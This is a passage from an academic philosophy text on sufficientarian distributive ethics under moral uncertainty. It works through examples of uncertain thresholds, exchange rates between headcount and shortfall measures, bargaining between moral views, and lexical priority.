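The stepped weights that come from a few candidate thresholds look much like those in a view that Benbaji defends in *Sufficiency or Priority?* on quite different grounds. He thinks there are at least three thresholds. Below the lowest, someone loses the mental capacities that make him a person. The second separates pain from its absence, and has a counterpart in the poverty line. Above the third, any small benefit would be a luxury. On his multilevel doctrine, a benefit matters more when the recipient is below more of these thresholds, and two people between the same two thresholds have equal priority however far apart they are.

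It is not unusual for sufficientarians to use more than one threshold. Basili and colleagues find this unsurprising, because several sufficientarians set the main threshold so high that it invites comparison with a separate poverty line.

Suppose that on Benbaji's view a unit of benefit counts for 4 below all three lines, 3 between the first and second, 2 between the second and third, and 1 above the third. Dividing by 4 gives weights of 1, 3/4, 1/2 and 1/4. Someone who measures shortfall by adding up gaps would have the same weights if she gave a credence of 1/4 to each of the three lines and 1/4 to a threshold that nobody reaches. She needs the last 1/4 to match Benbaji's view that benefits to people in luxury, above the third line, still count for something.

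But the same weights have different explanations. Benbaji's lines all matter at once, and someone who accepts them has no doubt about where they are. The gap-adder thinks that only one of her candidates is the threshold, and if she found out which, only one step would remain. Benbaji can also defend the flat stretches more easily. He denies that differences between successive lines matter morally, whereas she must be certain that the threshold does not lie between successive candidates.

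Benbaji's examples require much steeper steps than uncertainty would normally produce. In one, without some resources, X would fall from just above −30 to −31 and cease to be a person. The same resources would raise Y from −25 to −20. Benbaji thinks we should help X, although Y would gain about five times as much. A gap-adder would agree only if her credence that a person has enough, averaged over the levels from −25 to −20, were at least about 80%. But Benbaji describes Y as badly off, so a gap-adder would presumably be confident that people at those levels don't have enough.

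His doctrine also gives the number of beneficiaries less weight than the size of the benefit. He would rather cure one young person of a deadly disease than give 100,000 patients one very pleasant day each, even if the pleasant days add up to more well-being. Someone who sums expected gaps would choose the pleasant days if all the patients were certain to remain below the threshold.

A smooth spread of credence is closer to what Benbaji calls "weak sufficientarianism", a view he describes but does not hold. It gives extra weight to benefits below a threshold, and this extra weight shrinks continuously to zero as the people who benefit get closer to the threshold. He contrasts it with strong versions, on which people just below the line have much more priority than people just above it. Adding up gaps from a known threshold is a strong view in this sense, because the weight drops from 1 to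 0 at the line. If someone who adds up gaps instead spreads her credence continuously up to some highest possible threshold, the weight declines gradually up to that threshold. The match is exact only if she also has some credence in a threshold that nobody reaches, because weak sufficientarians still count benefits above the line, but without special priority.

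## Credence divided between headcount and gap

Someone who doesn't know whether the threshold is 8, 10 or 12 can average over the three because she measures the same thing at each. If she is also unsure whether to count the people below the threshold or add up their shortfalls, she has to average numbers of people with amounts of well-being. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, calls two moral theories unit-comparable when it is meaningful to say that a difference in value on one is k times as large as a difference on the other. The headcount and the gap each determine how their own differences compare, but neither determines how a difference in headcount compares with a difference in gap.

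### The exchange rate

Let k be the number of units of shortfall that count as much as one whole person below the threshold, and let p be the credence in the headcount. The rest of the credence, 1 − p, goes to the absolute gap. With credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12, giving the two units to Ana lowers the expected headcount by 1/4 and the expected gap by 1.75. Giving them to Ben lowers the headcount by 1/2 and the gap by 1. In units of shortfall, the two options are worth

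- Ana: k·p × 1/4 + (1 − p) × 1.75
- Ben: k·p × 1/2 + (1 − p) × 1.

Ben's total is larger when k·p/4 exceeds 3(1 − p)/4, which is the same as

k·p/(1 − p) > 3.

At even credence, Ben gets the units if k, the number of units of shortfall that one person below the threshold counts as, is more than 3. If k is 1, her credence in the headcount has to exceed 3/4 before she helps Ben, and if k is 10, it has to exceed only 3/13, or about 0.23. When the threshold is certain to be 10, k has to exceed only 1 at even credence, so uncertainty about the threshold strengthens Ana's case.

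A person with this divided credence behaves like someone who is certain of a mixed measure. She ranks distributions as if each person below the threshold added a fixed k·p/(1 − p) units to the total gap, much as in the index that Fields and Bourguignon proposed. If her credence over thresholds has density f, her priority weight at w is

k·p·f(w) + (1 − p)·[1 − F(w)].

The second term never rises with w, but the first rises wherever the density does. Their sum falls only where f grows by a smaller proportion per unit than (1 − p)/(k·p). For the density that climbs from zero at 6 to a peak at 10 and returns to zero at 14, the priority weight at even credence with k = 3 is flat up to 6, rises until 9 and then falls. With k = 1, it rises only from 6 to 7. A low exchange rate therefore brings the averaged view closer to prioritarianism, while a high one preserves the priority that the headcount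 view gives to people near the likely threshold.

### The rate hidden in the FGT measures

Using the FGT measures, which put both quantities on a scale from 0 to 1, is itself a choice of k. A person with nothing scores 1 on the headcount, the normalised gap and the squared gap. A gap of T units therefore scores the same as one person below the threshold, so one person counts as T units of shortfall, and k is 8, 10 or 12 depending on where the threshold is.

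Giving Ana the units lowers the expected normalised gap by

1/4 × 1/8 + 1/2 × 2/10 + 1/4 × 2/12 ≈ 0.173,

and giving them to Ben lowers it by

1/2 × 1/10 + 1/4 × 2/12 ≈ 0.092.

The difference is 0.08125 in Ana's favour on the gap, against 0.25 in Ben's favour on the headcount. Ben therefore gets the units when 0.25p exceeds 0.08125(1 − p), which happens when p is above 0.08125/0.33125, or about 0.245. Someone who thinks the gap is three times as likely as the headcount to be the right measure still gives the units to Ben.

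Normalising the gap is harmless when we use one measure at a known threshold, but it matters when we average two measures. In Shields's upward transfers case, with the threshold at 100, raising one person from 99 to 100 lowers the headcount by 1 and the normalised gap by 0.01. Raising another from 1 to 99 leaves the headcount unchanged and lowers the normalised gap by 0.98. If we divide our credence evenly between the measures, the average reductions are 0.505 and 0.49, so we should help the person at 99. This is the same implausible result as using the headcount alone, even though helping the person at 1 would reduce the gap 98 times as much.

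Replacing the gap with the squared gap makes the problem worse. On the FGT scale, it lowers the credence in the headcount needed to favour Ben from 0.245 to about 0.174, although we would expect it to raise that credence, since someone who squares gaps favours Ana more strongly. The credence falls because squaring a fraction makes it smaller. The squared gaps of people fairly near the threshold are close to zero, so the headcount outweighs them at a lower credence.

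The rate also depends on where we put zero on the well-being scale. If we add 100 to every level and every threshold, one person counts as about 110 units of shortfall, and Ben gets the units once p exceeds 0.027. We can defend the FGT convention as an exchange rate only if the scale has a natural zero and being at zero is equally bad on both measures. A headcounter has no obvious reason to accept the second condition, since on her view being at zero is no worse than being just below the threshold.

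### Giving each view equal say

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty have proposed several general rules for weighing theories that share no unit. The rules give equal influence to theories held with equal credence, whatever numbers we first used to represent the theories.

Ted Lockhart's rule makes the distance between the best and worst options the same on every theory. MacAskill and colleagues think this gives too much influence to theories that sort almost every option into two classes. They prefer to equalise the variance, the average squared distance of the options' scores from their mean. One of their arguments starts from the fact that an indifferent theory, on which all options are equally good, can never affect a decision. If we plot a theory's scores as a point in space, with one dimension per option, its distance from the nearest indifferent theory is proportional to the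 standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of its scores. On this argument, giving theories equal influence means putting each one at the same distance from its nearest indifferent theory.

In *Fixed-Sum Choiceworthiness Distribution in Maximizing Expected Choiceworthiness*, Leicht (2023) proposes dividing the same fixed sum of points among the options under each theory. To find an option's points under a theory, we divide its score by the total of the theory's scores and multiply by the fixed sum.

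If the only options are to help Ana or help Ben, equal range and equal variance agree. Each measure ranks one option above the other, and the distance between the two options is the same on both measures, so the units go to whichever person the more probable measure favours. This corresponds to an exchange rate of k = 3.

The rules give different values of k when she can also leave the units unused. The three options then lower the expected headcount by 0, 1/4 and 1/2, and the expected gap by 0, 1.75 and 1. The ranges are 1/2 and 1.75, so equal range gives k = 1.75 ÷ 0.5 = 3.5. The standard deviations are about 0.204 and 0.717, so equal variance gives k of about 3.51. The reductions total 0.75 and 2.75, so the fixed-sum rule gives k = 2.75 ÷ 0.75, or about 3.67.

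We could also apply the first two rules to every level a person might have, not just those on offer. Suppose these levels run from 0 to 20. Her score on the averaged headcount then ranges from 1 down to 0 and her expected gap from 10 down to 0, so equal range sets k at 10, which is roughly the FGT convention again. Equal variance, with every level weighted equally, gives about 6.9. This rate is lower because the averaged headcount scores most levels either 1 or 0, which makes its variance large for its range. In this respect it is close to the kind of theory that MacAskill and colleagues had in mind.

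| Rule | k | Ben gets the units if credence in the headcount exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Equal range or equal variance, two options | 3 | 0.50 |
| Equal range, three options | 3.5 | 0.462 |
| Equal variance, three options | 3.51 | 0.461 |
| Fixed sum of reductions in shortfall | 3.67 | 0.45 |
| Equal variance, levels 0 to 20 | 6.9 | 0.30 |
| Equal range, levels 0 to 20 | 10 | 0.23 |
| Fixed sum of total value, two options | 27.4 | 0.10 |

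The last row uses the fixed-sum rule with a different starting point. It scores each option by the expected number of people with enough (0.5 if Ana gets the units and 0.75 if Ben does) and by expected well-being up to the threshold (17.5 and 16.75), rather than by the reduction in shortfall. The ranking of the options and the differences between them stay the same. But the well-being scores are so large that the difference between them, 0.75, becomes very small when we divide by their total. Leicht allows us to choose the starting point for a theory without a natural zero, and treats the choice as an expression of how much is at stake under that theory. For the gap, this means that we have to decide how much is at stake before we can apply the rule, even though we wanted the rule because we didn't know that.

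### When the verdict depends on the other options

In the first two rows of the table, adding the option to leave the units unused changes the credence needed for Ben to get them, even though both measures rank that option last and so nobody would choose it. For example, if her credence in the headcount is 0.48, then under equal range the units go to Ana when there are two options and to Ben when the third is added.

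Sepielli (2013), in *Moral uncertainty and the principle of equity among moral theories*, objects that Lockhart's rule makes the comparison between two acts depend on what else the agent could do. Equal variance has the same fault if we calculate it from the available options. MacAskill and colleagues accept this but tentatively keep to the available options, because nobody can survey all the conceivable ones. They stress that equal variance is a procedure for making decisions when there is no fact about how two theories compare. Using it therefore involves no claims about the stakes that could contradict each other from one decision to the next.

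That answers the charge of inconsistency, but the results are still strange. Two charities with the same credences and the same applicants would help different people if one was allowed to keep the money and the other wasn't. Calculating from all conceivable levels avoids this, but someone must choose where the levels end. If they run to 40 instead of 20, the credence Ben needs under equal variance rises from 0.30 to 0.32.

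Splitting one option into two nearly identical ones also changes the variance and the fixed sum. MacAskill and colleagues have a good solution to this problem, which Leicht adopts. They assign each option a size and divide that size when the option is split, so the two halves together count as much as the original. This does not help with the option of leaving the units unused, because that is a new option and not half of an old one.

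### Common ground and mixed views

We could also look for what the headcount and the gap have in common. On both measures, it is an improvement when someone comes to have enough, so we might assume that this improvement is worth the same on each. On both, it is also twice as good to bring two people from 9 to a known threshold of 10 as to bring one.

The exchange rate depends on which person we choose. Bringing someone from 9 to 10 removes one person and one unit of shortfall, so k would be 1. If we start with Ana at 7, k is 3, and if we start with someone at zero, it is 10. MacAskill and colleagues raise this problem for utilitarianism and a prioritarian view that takes the square root of years lived. Some agreement about ratios is not enough to fix a common unit between the two theories. If both value nine extra years equally for people who have lived 16 years, one prioritarian unit is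 worth 9 utilitarian units, but if the people have lived 64 years, it is worth about 16.5.

A third view can sometimes supply k, the exchange rate between headcount and gap. MacAskill and colleagues imagine Abel, who is unsure whether pleasure, achievement or both matter, but knows how he would weigh them if both did. They think he can reasonably use that weight to compare the theory that only pleasure matters with the theory that only achievement does. A sufficientarian might be in a similar position if she has some credence in Timmer's idea that having enough is good in one respect and that the depth of a shortfall matters too. If she thinks that on this mixed view a person below the threshold counts as much as five units of shortfall, she can also set k at 5 when comparing the pure headcount and gap views. Setting aside her credence in the mixed view, Ben then gets the units if the headcount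 view has more than 3/8 of the remaining credence.

This seems the most promising source for k, because it relies on a judgement about cases rather than on the arithmetic of the option set. Someone can ask herself, for example, whether it is better to bring one person from 9 to 10 or to reduce another's shortfall by five units while leaving him below the threshold. But this requires her to take a mixed view seriously. If she is sure that one or the other of the pure views is right, her answer may show only which of them she finds more convincing.

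She may also be unsure about k. MacAskill and colleagues allow for several versions of one theory that rank everything alike but differ in how much is at stake, and they suggest dividing credence among the versions. Suppose she thinks k is equally likely to be 1 or 9. If a unit of shortfall has a fixed value and she is unsure how much a person counts, her average k is 5, and at even credence between the measures she helps Ben. But if a person below the threshold has a fixed value and she is unsure how much a unit of shortfall counts, she should average 1 and 1/9, which gives 5/9 of a person per unit. Then k is 1.8, and she helps Ana. So even with a complete set of credences about k, she also needs to know whether the value of a person or the value of a unit of shortfall is uncertain.

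### Bargaining between the views

*Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining* (Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant 2025) avoids exchange rates by giving each of a person's moral views an imaginary representative, who owns a share of the person's resources equal to the person's credence in that view. The representatives can spend their shares as they like or make deals that leave both sides better off. The theory needs no common unit, because two people can make a deal without first working out whose satisfaction is greater.

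The conflict in the example depends on both units having to go to the same person. If Ana and Ben could get one each, the representatives of the two views would have little to bargain about. At even credence, each representative would control one unit. The gap view's representative would give one unit to Ana, raising her to 8, and the headcount view's representative would give the other to Ben, raising him to 10. The expected headcount would fall by 0.75, more than under either original option, and the expected gap would fall by 1.75, the same as if Ana got both units.

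Suppose the budget is larger, with 100 indivisible grants of two units each, and at least 100 people are in Ana's position and at least 100 in Ben's. Averaging with a fixed k gives all the grants to one group, unless the two tie. The representatives would give 50 to each group, which lowers the expected headcount by 37.5 and the expected gap by 137.5.

A training scheme could instead use the whole budget to lower the headcount by 45 and the gap by 150. Neither representative would choose it if deciding alone, since helping people like Ben lowers the headcount by 50 and helping people like Ana lowers the gap by 175. But both prefer it to the even split, so they can agree on it. To choose between possible deals, Kaczmarek and colleagues use the mathematician John Nash's rule, which picks the deal with the largest product of the two gains over what would happen without a deal. For the training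 scheme the product is 7.5 × 12.5 = 93.75, and no mixture of the scheme with the other grants has a larger one. Measuring shortfall in units a tenth of the size would make every product ten times as large and leave the ranking of deals unchanged.

Bargaining removes the need to choose k, but we still have to choose what happens if there is no deal, and that choice affects the outcome. Lloyd discusses an alternative from Hilary Greaves and Owen Cotton-Barratt in which the representatives draw lots for control of the whole budget. Suppose we have 60% credence in a view on which the value of a share of the budget is the square root of that share. On that view, a guaranteed 36% of the budget is as good as a 60% chance of all of it, so its representative would settle for much less than 60%. A squared-gap view also has diminishing returns, because each further unit for the same person matters less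 than the one before. Under the property-rights approach, a representative can always refuse a deal and keep a share equal to the view's credence, which is 60% in this example.

When the benefit is indivisible, as it originally was for Ana and Ben, the two representatives want opposite things and have nothing to trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest either holding a lottery in which Ben's chance of getting the units equals the credence in the headcount, or choosing the option that the lottery would be most likely to select, so that Ben gets the units whenever p is above 1/2. They say they disagree with one another about whether it is acceptable to randomise over serious moral choices.

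With two options, the second method gives the same verdict as equal range, and it ignores how much is at stake on each measure. If she has 51% credence in the headcount, it favours the person at 99 over the person at 1 in Shields's case, even if she is convinced that one person below the threshold counts as only two or three units of shortfall. Bargaining therefore suits someone who has no idea what k is. If she has even a rough idea, the method discards relevant information.

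The result of bargaining also depends on how we group decisions. Suppose she is evenly divided between the measures and faces two choices. In one, she can give two units to Ben or to someone at 5. In the other, she can help Davies's Josiah, who would go from 7 to 9, or Kate, who would go from 1 to 7. Helping Ben lowers the expected headcount by 1/2 more than helping the person at 5, and helping Josiah lowers it by 1/4 more than helping Kate. But helping the person at 5 lowers the expected gap by 1 more than helping Ben, and helping Kate lowers it by 4.25 more than helping Josiah. If we take the choices separately, bargaining leads to a coin toss in each. If we take them together, the representatives can agree to help Ben and Kate, which lowers the expected headcount by 0.5 and the expected gap by 7, compared with 0.375 and 5.375 under the coin tosses.

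Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that her options are whatever plans she can decide on at the time, so she should consider the two choices together if she can settle both now. This is reasonable, but it means that a sufficientarian who learns of Kate a day late may owe Ben something different. A fixed k avoids this problem because the value of the two choices together is the sum of their separate values.

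### Linked credences

The choice of threshold and the choice of measure are probably not independent, although so far the credence in each threshold has been the same whichever measure is right. Timmer's remarks about very low thresholds suggest that someone who thinks enough means enough to survive has some reason to count heads, because falling slightly short of survival may be as bad as falling far short. Someone who thinks enough means contentment has more reason to add up gaps, since people can be more or less discontented.

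Suppose she has a credence of 1/2 in each measure and the usual credences of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12. If the questions are independent, she divides her credence in each threshold equally between the measures. If they are linked, she might be certain of the headcount given a threshold of 8, certain of the gap given 12, and evenly divided given 10. Her overall credences in the thresholds and in the measures are the same in both cases. The table shows which person each combination favours, by how many units of shortfall, and how much credence she gives it.

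| Threshold and measure | Favours | Credence if independent | Credence if linked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, headcount | Ana by k | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 8, gap | Ana by 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 10, headcount | Ben by k | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 10, gap | Ana by 1 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 12, headcount | neither | 1/8 | 0 |
| 12, gap | neither | 1/8 | 1/4 |

With independent credences, the headcount rows favour Ben by k/4 − k/8 = k/8 and the gap rows favour Ana by 3/8, so Ben gets the units if k is above 3, as before. With linked credences, the two headcount rows cancel out and the gap favours Ana by 1/4, so she gets the units whatever k is.

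If we averaged over thresholds first, using the overall credences, and then over measures, we would miss this. We would take the headcount to favour Ben by 1/4 of a person, although someone with linked credences thinks that if the headcount is right, the threshold is as likely to be 8 as 10. The correct method is to average each measure over the thresholds that are likely if that measure is right. The priority weight becomes

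k·p·f_H(w) + (1 − p)·[1 − F_G(w)],

where f_H is the density of credence over thresholds given the headcount, and F_G(w) is the credence that a person at w has enough given the gap.

The link also changes where priority rises with well-being. Suppose that the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 4 to 8 if the headcount is right, and anywhere from 8 to 16 if the gap is right. With credence split evenly and k = 3, the priority weight is 0.5 below 4 and 0.875 from 4 to 8. It drops to 0.5 just above 8, then falls steadily to zero at 16. From 4 upwards, this looks like a prioritarian's weight with a large drop at 8, the top of the survival range. Priority rises with well-being only at 4, because people too far below 4 for a small benefit to bring them up to it get less priority than people between 4 and 8, who might be just short of the survival threshold.

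## Absolute priority below an uncertain threshold

The measures of shortfall considered so far give no value to benefits above the threshold. Many sufficientarians think such benefits have some value but that every benefit below the threshold comes first. As Knight reports, Crisp gives "absolute priority" to people below the level at which compassion enters, and Huseby, in his 2010 article, gives it to anyone below what he calls the maximal sufficiency threshold. Absolute priority is appealing partly because it limits how much small benefits can count when added together. Huseby complains that for an ordinary prioritarian, enough minor disappointments can outweigh one person's excruciating and lasting pain.

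Knight replies that we accept some trade-offs of this kind. Suppose an airport can either overhaul a shabby terminal at no risk to anyone or build a new one. The new terminal would give ten million passengers a year a shorter queue and nicer surroundings, but a handful of construction workers would probably be seriously injured building it. He thinks building it is permissible.

He also argues that absolute priority is excessive in four respects. With the threshold at 100, it has these implications:

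- **Size of the benefit.** Two people at 100 are better than one at 200 and one at 99, although one person loses 100 units so that the other can gain one.
- **Number of people.** Eleven people at 100 are better than ten at 200 and one at 99. This would still be so if the ten were ten billion.
- **Responsibility and desert.** Suppose hard-working "saints" deserve 200 and "sinners", who burned down their own houses, deserve 90. Saints at 100 and sinners at 200 are better than saints at 200 and sinners at 99.
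- **Distribution above the threshold.** Three people at 300, 100 and 100 are better than three at 200, 200 and 99.

Crisp could answer that only nontrivial benefits have absolute priority, and that one unit is trivial. But then a tiny increase in a benefit's size, just enough to make it nontrivial, would take it from counting for almost nothing to outweighing any benefit to people above the threshold.

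Widerquist (2010) argues in *How the Sufficiency Minimum Becomes a Social Maximum* that rare diseases and accidents will always push some people below the threshold, and that we can always spend more on harder and harder cases. If those cases come first, nothing is left for anyone to consume above the threshold.

### Why infinite weights break the average

Suppose each unit of well-being above the threshold has the same value. If a unit below the threshold is worth any finite number of units above it, then enough units above the threshold will outweigh the one below. So to express absolute priority with a single number, we have to give benefits below the threshold infinite value.

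Smith (2025), in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, explains why this goes wrong when we are uncertain. ("Lexical priority" is another name for absolute priority.) A doctor can choose among three drugs that would all cure a fatal disease. The chance of a fatal reaction is one in five for the first, one in a hundred for the second and one in a hundred million for the third. If a death is infinitely bad, then any chance of one is also infinitely bad, so the three drugs come out equally good.

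If our credences in thresholds of 8, 10 and 12 are 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, giving the two units to either Ana or Ben likewise has infinite expected value, so we can no longer say that Ana should get them. Moving a unit from Ben to Ana has no defined expected value, because it combines an infinite expected benefit with an infinite expected loss.

### Averaging ordered pairs

We can avoid these problems by giving each option two scores, one for the shortfall it removes and one for the well-being it adds above the threshold. We compare options by the first score and use the second only to break ties. MacAskill and colleagues use pairs of this kind for moral theories that recognise two levels of importance, and Smith, following Chad Lee-Stronach, uses them to model absolute priority. When the threshold is unknown, we average each score separately.

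Ana's move from 7 to 9 then scores (1.75, 0.25), and Ben's move from 9 to 11 scores (1, 1). Ana gets the units because 1.75 is more than 1. Each pair adds up to 2, the total gain in well-being, so when two options tie on the first score, the one with the larger total gain wins.

The first score is the fall in the expected gap, so a small benefit at w counts in proportion to P(T > w). This allows trade-offs that absolute priority ruled out. If the threshold is certain to be 10, raising Ben from 9 to 10 outranks giving one unit each to any number of people at 11. With the divided credence, his unit counts for 3/4 and each of theirs for 1/4, so benefiting four of them outranks benefiting him. Benefiting three of them does too, because it ties on the first score and wins on the second.

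Above 12, however, P(T > w) is zero, so the highest threshold with any credence becomes the only absolute cut-off. Raising someone from 11.9 to 12 has a first score of 0.1 × 1/4 = 0.025, while giving a million units to a person at 13 has a first score of zero. The person at 11.9 therefore comes first, although the credence that she already has enough is 3/4. The problem isn't limited to trivial benefits, since raising someone from 11 to 12 also outranks the million units. Counting the people below the threshold, instead of measuring their shortfall, doesn't avoid the problem either, because raising a person from 11.9 to 12 lowers the expected headcount by 1/4.

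Uncertainty can answer Knight's objection at the likely threshold, but the objection can return at a higher, less likely one. Suppose we are almost sure that the threshold is 100 but have a small credence p that it is 150. Lowering someone from 200 to 100 creates an expected shortfall of 50p, while raising another person from 99 to 100 removes a shortfall of 1. If p is above 2%, it is better to leave the two people at 200 and 99. If ten people would have to drop from 200 to 100 to raise that one person, p only has to be above 0.2%. But if one person has 250 and another has 149, and the alternative is 150 for both, we must still take 100 units from the first person to give one to the second, who almost certainly has enough already.

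Widerquist's problem also changes. Suppose that 1,000 dollars buys either one unit for a patient far below every possible threshold or one unit each for ten people at 11. If the threshold is certain to be 10, the patient comes first. With our usual credences, the ten units count for 2.5 and the patient's for 1, so the hard case no longer absorbs all the money. But as long as hard cases remain, nothing is available for anyone above 12, so the social maximum has only moved up from 10 to 12.

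### If credence never runs out

There may be no highest threshold to which a sufficientarian gives some credence. MacAskill and colleagues argue against giving absolutist moral theories zero credence, because on the standard understanding of credence this means being certain that no evidence could change one's mind. By the same reasoning, someone with zero credence in every threshold above 12 must be certain that no argument could persuade her that a person at 12 lacks something they need.

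If P(T > w) is positive at every level w, every benefit has a positive first score. No benefit then has absolute priority over all others, and the second score only breaks ties. With the exponential credences from earlier, for example, a sufficientarian who accepts absolute priority agrees with the corresponding prioritarian whenever the prioritarian has a strict preference.

However, this makes choices among the well off depend on very small credences. Suppose she is 99.9% sure that the threshold is at or below 50. Almost all of her credence then supports giving a benefit to whichever person above 50 would gain more from it. Yet the remaining 0.1% settles the choice unless it produces a tie. If that 0.1% is split evenly between thresholds of 60 and 100, one unit for a person at 55 outweighs 1.9 units for a person at 70.

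### Very small credences with unlimited effect

Philosophers who work on moral uncertainty call this problem fanaticism. In an example from MacAskill and colleagues, Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie that would mildly harm someone. He is 99% confident in utilitarianism and 1% confident in a view on which lying is wrong whatever the consequences. If lying is infinitely bad on that view, he should not lie, which seems absurd.

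Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, distinguishes two problems that can occur together in such cases. Infinite values can leave the expected value of an option undefined, whereas "swamping" occurs when an unlikely theory determines the choice because the stakes are so high according to that theory. Ordered pairs avoid the first problem but not the second. The doctor can now choose the safest drug, but a one-in-a-billion credence in a threshold of 12 would still determine the choice between people at 11.9 and 13 if the rest of our credence were on lower thresholds. Such a tiny credence has unlimited influence only above those other thresholds. It hardly matters in the choice between Ana and Ben, because larger credences also affect the first score.

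MacAskill and colleagues mainly respond that infinite stakes cause the same trouble when we are uncertain about non-moral facts, such as whether going to church leads to an infinitely good heaven. They expect the best solution to that problem to work for moral uncertainty too, but think nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory one.

We might ignore very small credences. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that this leads to paradoxes when we combine actions. Suppose that producing an artistic masterpiece has absolute priority over relieving poverty, but only if its probability is above some cut-off. Two artists would each be slightly less likely than the cut-off to produce a masterpiece if we gave them a grant. If we consider each grant separately, we should give the money to the poor instead. But if we consider the grants together, the chance of at least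 one masterpiece is above the cut-off, so we should support both artists.

This problem largely doesn't arise when we are uncertain about a shared threshold. If our credence that a person at 11.9 falls short is 0.5%, our credence that at least one of a thousand such people falls short is also 0.5%, since either all of them do or none does. Huemer's problem returns if we are unsure of people's well-being levels. If each of a thousand people had an independent 0.5% chance of falling short, at least one of them almost certainly would.

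Ignoring small credences raises other difficulties. We can't ignore each unlikely threshold separately, because someone who spreads her credence evenly over a thousand candidates would have to ignore them all. We should instead ignore benefits at levels where P(T > w) is below some minimum. With the exponential credences, a minimum of 1% puts the absolute cut-off at about 46, and a minimum of 0.1% puts it at about 69. So the choice of minimum decides where absolute priority ends, and it is hard to justify one choice over the other. Ignoring small credences also doesn't help the person at 13 in our main example, because a credence of 1/4 is not small.

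Smith suggests deciding which risks to ignore based on how abnormal an outcome would be rather than how improbable it is. This makes some sense for drug reactions and road accidents, but it is unclear what would make one moral threshold more abnormal than another.

MacAskill and colleagues point out that Doug could compare the moral views by assuming that lying is equally bad on both, instead of assuming that saving a life is equally good on both. Saving lives would then be infinitely more important on the utilitarian view than on the absolutist one, and he should lie. They find this comparison less natural but think he should give it some credence.

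Suppose our sufficientarian has a 1% credence in utilitarianism and divides the other 99% over the three thresholds as before. If she treats a unit of well-being on the utilitarian view as equal to a unit of shortfall, every benefit gets a first score. Raising a person from 11.9 to 12 scores 0.1 × (0.99 × 1/4 + 0.01) = 0.02575, and each unit for a person at 13 scores 0.01, so the person at 13 takes priority if he would gain more than about 2.6 units. But even a one-in-a-billion credence in this version of utilitarianism would end absolute priority, so a very small credence still has an unlimited effect, this time in the other direction.

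MacAskill and colleagues also suggest treating absolutist theories as mere rankings and combining them with the Borda rule, a voting method that scores an option by how many alternatives it beats. With only two options, the winner is the one ranked higher by thresholds with more total credence. A large benefit to the person at 13 therefore beats a small one to the person at 11.9, by 3/4 to 1/4. But this method discards all information about the size of benefits, which we needed to average shortfalls.

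Makins proposes that we ask how much we would want an option if a moral theory were true, rather than how much value the theory gives it. A sufficientarian could then say that even if absolute priority were correct, she would not care infinitely more about a unit below the threshold than about a unit above it. This prevents the swamping, but someone who wants above all to do what is right might have to say that she would care infinitely more.

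### Finite weights and the shift thesis

Huemer thinks the simplest solution is to give up infinite weights. If we have a reason of finite weight W when some condition certainly holds, we have a reason of weight pW when it holds with probability p. Knight also recommends replacing absolute priority with what he calls weighted sufficientarianism. This still fits the idea in *Sufficiency or Priority?* that benefits to people below the threshold should get "at least some priority".

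Suppose a unit counts for K below the threshold and for 1 above it. Its average weight for someone at w is

K × P(T > w) + 1 × [1 − P(T > w)] = 1 + (K − 1) × P(T > w).

With K = 5 and our usual credences, the weights at 7, 9, 11 and 13 are 5, 4, 2 and 1. Ana's two units count for 5 + 4 = 9 and Ben's for 4 + 2 = 6. Raising someone from 11.9 to 12 counts for 0.2, so any benefit of more than 0.2 units to a person at 13 outweighs it. A one-in-a-million credence in a threshold of 50 now adds at most four millionths to any weight.

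A large K can still cause swamping. If K is a million, that one-in-a-million credence nearly doubles the weight of benefits to people between 12 and 50. Uncertainty about K has a similar effect. Someone who is 99% sure that K is 5 and gives the other 1% to K being 1,000 has an average K of 14.95, if a unit above the threshold has the same value on both hypotheses. If she has any credence that the priority is absolute, her average is infinite.

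Knight warns that finite weights do not automatically meet his objection. If K is 101 and the threshold is certain to be 100, two people at 100 still rank above one at 200 and one at 99, by 20,200 to 20,199. A credence of more than 1 in 5,000 that the threshold is instead 150 would reverse this ranking. Knight also notes that weighted sufficientarians have to justify their choice of weights, whereas defenders of absolute priority do not. But absolute priority also yields weights of 101 and 1, except in ties, if we have a credence of 1/101 that no amount is enough and the rest of our credence is on a threshold of 100. So defenders of absolute priority may be able to avoid choosing K only if they are certain that some amount is enough.

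The formula also bears on Shields's shift thesis, which says that our reasons to benefit people change once they have enough. More exactly, he thinks the marginal weight of those reasons has "a discontinuity in the rate of change" at the threshold. With a known threshold and K = 5, the weight drops from 5 to 1 in one step. With our three candidates, it drops by 1 at 8, by 2 at 10 and by 1 at 12. Huseby (2017) mentions Gustaf Arrhenius's suggestion that prioritarianism consists of many small shifts, which would make Shields's view, with its single shift, a minimal form of prioritarianism. Dividing our credence among more thresholds likewise breaks one large shift into many small ones.

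If the credence is continuous, whether any shift remains depends on its shape. If it is spread evenly from 6 to 14, the average weight is 5 at well-being levels up to 6, falls by half a unit per unit of well-being between 6 and 14, and is 1 from 14 upwards. Its rate of change jumps at 6 and 14, but not at the average threshold of 10. If the density instead rises from zero at 6 to a peak at 10 and falls back to zero at 14, the rate of change never jumps. The average weight then has no shift in Shields's sense, even though we are certain that there is a shift somewhere.

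### Two thresholds

Huseby later proposed using a lower threshold for the positive thesis and an upper one for the negative thesis, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. If benefits below the lower threshold L have absolute priority, the highest value of L to which someone gives any credence is still an absolute cut-off. But that cut-off is likely to be lower, because someone who finds contentment a plausible standard of enough can use it for the upper threshold U instead of L. If she thinks L is either 8 or 10, a person at 11.9 has no absolute priority over a person at 13. Even a one-in-a-billion credence that L is 12 would restore that priority.

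Knight lists Huseby's 2020 article among the works that reject absolute priority, and with finite weights two thresholds cause no special difficulty. Suppose a unit counts for K below L, for 1 between L and U, and for nothing above U. Its average weight is

P(U > w) + (K − 1) × P(L > w).

If K is 5, L is equally likely to be 8 or 10, and U is equally likely to be 12 or 14, the weights at 7, 9, 11 and 13 are 5, 3, 1 and 1/2. The formula uses the credences about L and U separately, so we do not need to know how they are linked. Anyone above 14 still gets no weight, so a person at 13 takes priority over everyone above 14. She does so without infinite weight, because the decision-maker thinks that nothing is at stake above 14.

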